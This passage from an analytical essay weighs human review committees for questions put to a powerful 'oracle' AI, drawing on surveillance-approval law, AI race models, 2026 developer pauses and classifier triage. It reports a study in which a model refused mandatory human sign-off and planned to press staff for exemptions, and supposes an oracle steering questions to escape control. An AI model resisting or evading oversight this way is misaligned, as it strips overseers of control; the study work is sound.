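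In November, the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and more than 25 civil society groups objected. Congress had not decided by 18 November. If it does nothing, the current authorisation will expire in March 2027, and the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

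The dispute over warrants is about who should approve a search. An FBI lawyer knows the work and can answer quickly, but has the same employer as the agent. A judge is more independent but would probably take longer. Violation rates have fallen since 2021, but critics are still not persuaded that the FBI should approve its own searches. The public would have similar reasons to distrust an AI company whose employees approved its customers' questions.

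### Britain's independent approvers

In Britain, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations decides on requests for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. It began work in 2019, after the European Union's highest court ruled that the police should normally need approval from a court or independent body before obtaining such data. Its staff answer to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, not to the police.

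A detective who wants a suspect's call records first takes the request to a trained specialist, who checks that it is lawful and practical. An officer at the independent office then decides whether the request is necessary for a purpose the law allows, and whether the likely benefit justifies the intrusion. The officer can approve the request, refuse it or send it back for more detail.

The law has two large exceptions. In urgent cases, a senior officer in the organisation that wants the data can approve the request, but the approval lasts only three days. The intelligence agencies can also approve their own requests when national security is at stake. Independent approval therefore covers mostly routine police work, and the requests for which delay would do the most harm can go ahead without it.

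The American emergency exception is narrower in one respect, because the agent must expect the search to help prevent death or serious injury. In Britain, someone other than the investigator must still approve an urgent request. An oracle project could adopt both rules by limiting its exception to threats to life and keeping a duty officer available at all hours to approve urgent questions. Exempting national security altogether would be harder to defend for an oracle, since some of the most dangerous questions would come from people working on weapons or cyberattacks.

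This comparison concerns the legal design of the two systems. It cannot tell us which is faster or better at stopping improper requests.

### What an oracle committee could borrow

Both systems show that officials can judge requests one at a time when they have a clear legal test and a written explanation from a known person. An oracle committee could use much the same test, asking what the user wants to achieve, which facts support the request, and whether a narrower question would do. That would help the committee assess the user who claims to expect mistreatment from a coworker, because it is harder to supply specific facts that a reviewer can check than to make the claim.

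The test works less well when the danger lies in an unknown answer. An FBI lawyer does not know what a search will find, but does know that it can return only existing messages involving known targets. An improper search mainly harms someone's privacy, and officials can limit that harm afterwards by deleting data or recalling a report. An oracle might produce a method that nobody has had before, as in the example of the radio engineer and the encryption problem. If several people had already read the method, an audit within 180 days could not undo the disclosure.

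The same difference changes what error rate is acceptable. If one search in 500 lacks enough facts to justify it, the FBI can retrain the agents and apologise to the people affected. At that rate, a committee that approved 1,500 questions a year would approve three unjustified ones, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A database also has no aims and returns whatever matches the search term. An oracle that aimed to escape, however, could choose its answers to influence what people ask next. It might tell an honest engineer that the solution depends on a certain piece of software, and the engineer would then ask how to write it. The committee would see a known user with a lawful purpose, specific facts and a narrow question, so both the American and the British tests would favour approval.

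## Whether rivals would bypass slow review

An FBI agent who finds the approval procedure too slow cannot run the search elsewhere, because nobody else holds that database, but someone waiting for an oracle committee may well have an alternative. The third premise of the argument from impracticality is that rivals who skip review will gain on those who wait. This competition would threaten even a project that asks only a dozen questions a year.

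### Four ways round a committee

Bypass means getting the answer without the review. It can happen in four ways:

- A rival developer or state puts the question to its own oracle without review.
- Users switch to a system that answers at once.
- Staff put questions to the oracle behind the committee's back.
- The organisation relaxes its own rule.

Only a few companies and governments can bypass review with a comparable system of their own, but almost any user can switch to a competitor's. Suppose an answer is worth $10,000 today and loses $1,000 each day, while a competitor's system immediately gives an answer that is 80% as useful. The user does better to switch if review takes more than two days, and the five-person committee's average wait at 95% utilisation is just over three days.

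People who expect a refusal have the strongest reason to switch to a rival. A committee could therefore see fewer dangerous questions each year and conclude that review was working, when the same people were asking them elsewhere.

Impatient staff might bypass the committee, much as some FBI agents avoided giving a reason for their searches. An oracle project could make the system reject any question without the committee's electronic signature. But the engineers who maintain the system could presumably switch that check off, and they may also have the most questions to ask.

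Managers who want to relax the rule can widen the definition of an emergency or exempt their best customers. Losing customers through the other routes adds to the temptation, because a company's accounts show those losses but not the disasters that review prevented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies delaying a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

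### What teams give up in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The only disadvantage of precautions in this model is that they slow a team down, which is also the main disadvantage of a review committee.

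A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n equally careful teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

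s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with µ, because precautions seldom decide a race between teams of very different ability.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety, s, depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff would be less than s − Δ. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses only 30% of full safety when enmity is 1, and 60% when enmity is 0.5.

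The paper also covers races in which each team knows only its own capability, and in these, weaker teams take more risk. The table uses the paper's formulas with µ set to 2, which makes the largest possible gap in capability worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
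|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Extra teams usually add to the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, a larger field makes the winner more likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take few risks.

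Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the model does suggest that a developer would be most tempted to drop a slow review when hostile rivals are close behind.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Once both players in a pair had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. If developers behave the same way, a leading company may keep its review committee while the companies behind it abandon theirs.

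### When rivals can see each other slow down

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards. In several recent models, teams can react, as real developers can, and this leads to more hopeful conclusions.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance raises a firm's profits but also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If pressing on alone would raise a firm's future profits at a rate of 30% a year, the firm would rather stop once the risk of disaster also reaches 30% a year, provided its rival stops too. When each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes beyond this point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

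This cooperation depends on how quickly each firm can detect that the other has stopped, and on how much they trust each other. If it takes a firm a long time to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If firms learn sooner, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be reckless whatever happens, both race to the end.

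In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. If the firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. Both would therefore be better off keeping pace with safety research if racing carried a constant risk of disaster of more than 10% a year.

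Firms may not pace themselves even when they would be better off doing so. In the model, both pacing and racing are possible at intermediate levels of risk, and firms can end up racing because each expects the other to. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

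Information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Learning that a rival is close encourages teams to cut corners if they choose only once, but teams that can respond to each other can use information to reward restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds opposing effects within a single model, where states compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close.

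*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The difference probably lies in what a player can achieve by holding back. If a rival will go ahead regardless, a player who holds back gives up the prize without averting the catastrophe.

These models are an imperfect fit for a review committee. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down because a disaster would ruin them too. If a customer used an oracle's answer to attack a third country's power grid, most of the harm would fall on other people and the developer might well survive, so it would have less reason to hold back. Review is also hard for rivals to observe, because they can tell when a company postpones a product but not whether its committee still spends an hour on each question.

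### How much delay a lead can absorb

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to be cautious. Suppose it is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and stops work for a 14-day review at each new step in its research. Six reviews take 84 days and leave it six days ahead. A seventh puts it eight days behind. This assumes that the rival doesn't slow down. If the rival also stopped for a seven-day review at each step, the leader would lose only seven days per step and could complete 12 reviews and still be ahead.

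The 40-question inquiry fits easily into a 90-day lead at 80% utilisation, when it takes nearly seven weeks, but not at 95%, when it takes about 27 weeks. If the rival could ask the same questions without any wait, the lead would run out at just under 90% utilisation. A committee that keeps some of its time free is therefore more likely to survive competition.

Permanent review would eventually use up any fixed lead. If approval slows a project's research by 5%, the project loses about 18 days a year to an equally capable rival, and a 90-day lead lasts about five years. If approval slows it by 20%, the lead lasts about 15 months. A project with one urgent purpose could finish within that time. To stay ahead, a company that intends to sell answers indefinitely would need its rivals to slow down too, or some other advantage that renews its lead.

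Actual leads seem to be short. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei runs one of the companies in the race and argues for keeping China behind, so he is an interested party. A lead of six to twelve months would leave time for 13 to 26 consecutive 14-day reviews.

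The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and nobody can make their users submit questions to a committee. If such models match today's oracle in six to twelve months, refusing a question today mostly delays a dangerous answer by that long. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it, for instance to replace a form of encryption that the answer would break. After refusing a question, the committee would need a way to warn the people who have to prepare without telling everyone else what to look for.

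### The delays of 2026

Several frontier models were released late or were temporarily unavailable in 2026, though no developer had a committee review every question. Because these delays affected whole models, they can show how developers and investors react to lost time, but not how users react to a wait before each answer.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company did this to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

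Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The company described this as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a small part of a lead of a few months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Other research at the company continues during the delay.

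The 14-day wait causes more delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to each new model. The same group estimates that a continued wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

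These delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the critic Olle Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of the takeoff from its critical point. Six waits of 14 days would cause a delay of 84 days, as in the example of the 90-day lead, only if all useful work stopped during each wait. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that.

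An oracle project could reduce its losses in the same way, by letting researchers use a weaker system while the committee considers their questions. This would not help with questions that only the oracle can answer. A pause that barely sets a developer back also leaves very little time for safety work, and Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. This is weak evidence that investors tolerate caution, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and many things move a share price. Investors may simply have agreed with the forecasters that the delay would do little harm.

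The export controls that took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market on 12 June were a harsher test, because they affected products that people were already using. The models returned on 1 July, and Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counts twenty days without them. For the first two weeks, Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI without facing a similar restriction on its newest model, until GPT-5.6 had a limited release.

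Daily usage figures from Anthropic and its competitors for those weeks would be the best available evidence of how readily users switch and how many come back. Without them, the episode shows only that a government can impose a delay on one company and, within two weeks, restrict its closest domestic competitor as well. Neither company chose its restriction, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a developer would voluntarily keep up a slow review while others went ahead.

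AI developers say they find it hard to slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said earlier that year that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did.

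In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow its progress. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, according to Parekh. Such agreement is easy to give before anyone has to act on it, but it suggests that the firms may face a coordination problem, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each firm would hold back if it could rely on the others to do the same.

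In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practice, and describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages about a practice, those companies took much more interest in it. This is one executive's account of a strategy that favours the executive's own company. The argument is also more plausible for practices that impose little burden than for a committee that makes every customer wait.

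### Clauses that allow a developer to relax its rule

Some developers have said they might lower their safeguards if a rival operates without them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this when another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

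In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic similarly said it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound, though limited. If nine in ten dangerous askers can use a rival's unreviewed oracle, a committee that prevented $5,000 of harm per question now prevents only $500. At $1,000 per day of delay, even a one-day wait then costs more than the harm the review prevents.

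A developer that considers only the effect of its own review committee overlooks what developers could achieve together. Suppose two companies have equally capable oracles and neither reviews the questions. Each can truthfully say that introducing a committee alone would achieve little, because dangerous askers would go to the other company. If both introduced committees, they could stop most of those askers.

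OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit is only as strict as the rival's standard. If a competitor reviews nothing, a company could meet the requirement by reviewing one question in a hundred. An oracle project that wanted such a clause could make it harder to abuse by having someone with no stake in the revenue decide whether to invoke it, and by restoring the full rule automatically after a fixed period.

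### An AI that argued against human sign-off

Pressure to relax a review could also come from the AI being reviewed. For *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained versions of several models on different sets of principles and tested how strongly each resisted giving up power or independence. In one test, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5-35B trained to behave like a virtuous agent decided which documents a fictional law firm could withhold from the other side as legally privileged. People checked about 2% of its decisions.

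A second AI system, playing a junior partner, proposed that a person should approve every decision. The model replied that this would drastically reduce throughput while barely improving accuracy. When told that full sign-off might become mandatory, the model refused to comply and said it would press the firm's technical staff to build an exception for urgent documents into any approval step. A third system rated the model's resistance 9 out of 10.

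The test does not show that the model came up with the argument from impracticality on its own, because its instructions already stated that review of each document does not scale, that a single case had involved 412,000 documents, and that the firm's strategy depended on working at machine speed. The junior partner gave a deliberately weak reason for the change and then asked the model to argue against it. The score measured only how hard the model resisted, not how good its case was.

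The refusal is more troubling than the argument because nobody had told the model to defy the firm's policy. In these tests, models trained on the virtuous principles held on to their independence more strongly than models trained to be subordinate. But users could more easily get the subordinate models to help with harmful tasks.

The numbers in the scenario support both sides of the argument. Spending one minute on each of 412,000 documents would take nearly 6,900 hours, or 46 weeks for five reviewers working 30 hours a week each. The model's argument was that human review would change little, because checkers agreed with 99.1% of its decisions. But at that rate they would disagree with about 3,700 decisions in this case alone, and wrongly disclosing a single privileged document can do serious damage.

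An oracle committee should expect to hear fluent arguments for exempting some class of questions from review, and some of them may be correct. Basing the decision on the committee's own records and planted questions would be safer than relying on the oracle's advice.

### Common rules, treaties and a single project

If every competitor had to wait, review would put none of them at a disadvantage. A national law could impose the same wait on all domestic companies. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the government could block models whose safety lagged behind their abilities.

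None of this would require anyone to approve individual questions, but the embedded evaluators could make such a requirement enforceable by reading a committee's records and planting test questions in its queue. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

A law could also entrench the largest companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. A committee of five experts costs about the same for a large company as for a start-up, so requiring every developer to have one would burden small competitors most. A shared committee, funded by a levy on all developers, would reduce that problem.

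National law does not bind foreign rivals, and Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much this matters. Lifland's group believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, the group thinks the United States should go as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first, but he thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

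Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take. A leader might finish within its lead if the work takes a year, but if it takes ten, only an agreement or a rival's failure could provide the time. Permanent review of questions resembles the longer case. It is still needed after a particular model is safe, because an honest oracle can answer a malicious question.

Some scholars doubt that a country gains by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that there are severe difficulties with the view that the United States should try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else, even for someone who accepts much of its proponents' outlook. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a state that is behind in a dangerous technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the technology before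 it is safe only if it catches up with the leader. In those cases, a careful leader may have less to fear from losing a little of its lead than the size of the lead alone would suggest, as long as it stays ahead.

A treaty would have to give the state that is behind a reason to comply. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Both sides keep to the bargain because it benefits them. An oracle suits such an exchange because its owner could share reviewed answers about medicine or agriculture without handing over the machine. But when being first is very valuable, rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

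Inspectors would find it much harder to verify that questions are reviewed than to verify a limit on large computing centres. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and needs many specialised chips, whereas one unapproved question leaves hardly any trace outside the building. To detect it, inspectors would need access to tamper-proof records. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, each side would learn of a breach late or not at all, and cooperation breaks down under those conditions.

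Merging all the competitors into a single project would end the race instead of regulating it. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In the table, reducing the number of teams from five to two at full enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 33% when each team knows only its own capability.

A single project would own the only oracle, so one committee would review everyone's questions. Whoever controlled the queue would have great power, and governments would compete to have their questions reviewed first. A government that lost would have a reason to start its own project, and the race would resume with less trust than before.

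### Would it help to stop at oracles?

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, by the researcher Steve Byrnes, argues that agreeing to build only oracles might be easier than agreeing on how safe an acting AI has to be. This is a response to the objection that oracles are uncompetitive because an AI that acts by itself can do more and do it faster.

Byrnes argues that a safe design will always face competition from a more powerful and less safe one, so the world will have to agree on a limit at some point. Setting that limit at oracles has two advantages. First, a rule that an AI may only display output on a screen is simple, and outside auditors have at least a chance of checking it, whereas any rule about how cautious an acting AI must be would be vague and hard to enforce. Second, a single rogue employee might be able to remove the restraints from an acting AI, but turning an oracle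 into an AI that roams freely would probably take more technical work.

The argument assumes that someone already knows how to build a safe and honest oracle. Byrnes offered it with low confidence and added a note in 2022 saying that it contained errors and no longer reflected Byrnes's views. One commenter pointed out that speed gives people a reason to remove humans from the loop, as in high-frequency trading, and that a person who formally remains in the loop may make little practical difference. The commenter also expected companies and governments to insist that each upgrade of a useful system was still permitted.

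The leading models of 2026 already write and run software by themselves, so an agreement to allow only oracles would now mean withdrawing products that companies sell and customers depend on, which is harder than agreeing not to build them would have been.

Even where the argument succeeds, it supports a ban on AIs that act more than it supports prior approval of questions. An oracle that answers immediately complies with the rule limiting its output to a screen just as well as one whose users wait three days. An auditor could examine the machine to check that it has no other output, but would have to test the reviewers to find out whether five competent people really considered each question.

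## Reviewing only some questions: triage by risk and random sampling

A project that cannot have five experts review every question can have them review only the questions that look most dangerous (triage) or a random sample. Either method saves a great deal of work, but the AI then answers most questions before any person has seen them.

### Sorting a million questions

Suppose people ask an AI a million questions a day, 100 of which are dangerous. A classifier gives each question a risk score, and reviewers examine every question that scores above a threshold. The classifier can miss a dangerous question or flag a harmless one.

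Suppose a filter screens a million questions, 100 of which are dangerous. If it catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it misses five dangerous questions and sends reviewers about 10,100 questions, 95 of them dangerous and 9,999 harmless. Harmless questions are so common that even a 1% error rate produces more than a hundred false alarms for each dangerous question caught, so under 1% of the questions reviewers see are dangerous.

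At ten minutes each, the flagged questions would need about 280 reviewers working six hours a day. Reviewing all one million questions at that depth would need nearly 28,000.

Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but adds false alarms. The table gives some invented but plausible settings for the same million questions.

| Dangerous questions caught | Harmless questions flagged | Reviews a day | Share of reviews that concern a dangerous question | Dangerous questions missed | Reviewers |
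|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 2,090 | 4.3% | 10 a day | 58 |
| 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% | 5 a day | 280 |
| 99% | 5% | 50,094 | 0.2% | 1 a day | 1,392 |
| 99.9% | 20% | 200,080 | 0.05% | 1 every ten days | 5,558 |

Google has piloted this kind of filter on a real queue. A language model screened user content before people checked it against more than 20 policies (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, 2024). The model recognised 95.1% of the content that broke a policy and could decide 41.5% of the queue without a person.

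A filter like that would shorten a small committee's queue. At 95% utilisation, questions wait an average of 19 committee-hours. If the filter removed 41.5% of them, and those would have taken half as long to review as the others, the average wait would fall to about three hours. But about one dangerous question in 20 would reach the oracle with no human review.

### Safeguards in use

AI companies already use software to screen questions on a large scale, and software usually makes the final decision too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, screens every exchange. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together, and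 the system combines the two scores.

In December 2025, the team ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it judged requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

If each question in that 0.05% took ten minutes to review, a service with a million questions a day would need 14 reviewers. A service with 4.3 billion messages a day, the rough estimate for ChatGPT's current traffic, would need about 60,000.

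Cunningham and colleagues compared the system with three others. They paid outside testers to look for high-risk weaknesses, meaning any method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | High-risk weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
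| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the company's original classifiers. The difference in weaknesses found is less certain, because with so few successes, chance could explain much of it.

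The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the original classifiers. Compared with the earlier system in the table, which refused 0.073% of real requests, the drop is about a third.

One weakness in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because someone who finds a method that works can reuse it on other questions, so misses tend to cluster. The closest figure to a catch rate is for the original classifiers, which cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They therefore blocked about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, the same share as in the million-question example.

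Monitoring what an AI does, as well as what people ask it, can be more expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour in all outside use where the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost".

### Answers from a weaker model

A flagged request can go to a weaker model instead of being refused. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Opus 4.8 also answered when a classifier flagged a possible attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model. Users got a notice each time.

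According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newest version works in much the same way. In most applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also block a narrow set of riskier requests or pass them to another model.

This arrangement makes false alarms less costly. If a typical answer is worth $100,000, wrongly refusing 1% of harmless questions loses an average of $1,000 per harmless question. If the weaker model answers them instead, and its answers are worth 80% as much, the loss falls to $200, so the developer could flag five times as many harmless questions for the same loss. But an oracle project gains little from this when only the oracle can answer the question.

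Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. After a report of a weakness in June, the company tightened its cybersecurity classifier, and the new version raised more false alarms during routine coding.

At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful requests, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

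Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a test of how many harmful cybersecurity requests the classifiers flag. The classifiers "saturate" the test, meaning they score too well for it to show any further improvement. This result is reassuring about the kinds of request in the test, but it cannot show how the classifiers would handle an unfamiliar one.

Tests of Fable 5.1 also show how stricter rules reduce misses but increase false alarms. Anthropic tested the model without its classifiers on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. When software called the model directly, without standing instructions, the model responded safely to 94.7% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On Anthropic's own website, with standing instructions, it responded safely to 99.5% of the harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

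The launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the shadow deployment. A session can contain many requests, and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects. If every session had 20 requests and only one request in each affected session set off a classifier, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests.

False alarms can also hinder outside scrutiny. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

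### Which question to review first

The committee also has to decide which flagged questions to review first. If each question loses value at a steady rate while it waits, the cµ rule gives the order that loses the least value overall. The committee always takes the question with the highest c × µ, where c is the value the question loses per hour of waiting and µ is the number of such questions the committee could review in an hour. This product equals the value lost per hour divided by the review time.

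Suppose four questions are waiting:

| Question | Cost of delay per hour | Review time | cµ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power company under attack: which faults in our control software could the intruder use next? | $5,000 | 5 hours | 1,000 |
| A hospital network: which of two heart drugs saves more patients? | $2,000 | 1 hour | 2,000 |
| A battery maker: which electrolyte lasts longest? | $600 | half an hour | 1,200 |
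| A space agency: where should our probe land? | $0 | 1 hour | 0 |

Under the rule, the hospital goes first, then the battery maker, the power company and the space agency. The waiting costs $8,100 in total. If the committee started with the power company because its delay is the most expensive, the hospital would wait five hours and the battery maker six, and the total would be $13,600. The rule does not work for questions with a deadline, because their value does not fall steadily.

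The power company's question is the most urgent of the four. It is also the most dangerous, because the intruder could use the same answer, so it needs five hours of review. Urgency and danger will often go together, since people most urgently need to know about a weakness or a disease when it can do great harm.

The cµ rule gives a hurried committee a reason to examine such questions less. If the members cut the review of the power company's question to one hour, the question's score would rise to 5,000, it would go first, and the total cost of waiting would fall to $3,200. To avoid this, the committee could base the length of each review on the question's danger alone, and let urgency affect only its place in the queue.

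Content moderators face this conflict less. Thomas and colleagues suggest sending the most severe content to the front of the queue, or removing it without waiting for human review. Moderators reduce harm by acting quickly because a harmful post does damage while it stays up, whereas an oracle's dangerous answer does no damage until someone releases it.

### What a random sample can find

Sampling does not depend on anyone's estimate of risk. If reviewers examine 5% of questions at random, a single dangerous question has a 5% chance of being among them. If someone asks 20 dangerous questions, the chance that reviewers examine at least one is

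1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

That chance reaches 95% when someone asks 59 dangerous questions. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every dangerous question they see. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of catching someone who asks 20 dangerous questions falls to 56%.

Sampling is therefore better at finding persistent misuse than isolated cases, and it often detects that misuse late. Even if reviewers recognised every dangerous question they saw, a 5% sample would miss an average of 19 before catching the first. An organisation that has kept records can then review the same person's other questions. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests.

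Finding dangerous questions by sampling takes far more work than finding them by triage. A 5% sample of a million questions would occupy about 1,390 reviewers, who would see five of the day's 100 dangerous questions. With the classifier, 280 reviewers would see 95.

A sample is more useful for measuring how common dangerous questions are. If 1% of questions were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would contain none only 4.9% of the time. An organisation that finds none in 300 random checks can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At a million questions a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 dangerous questions daily.

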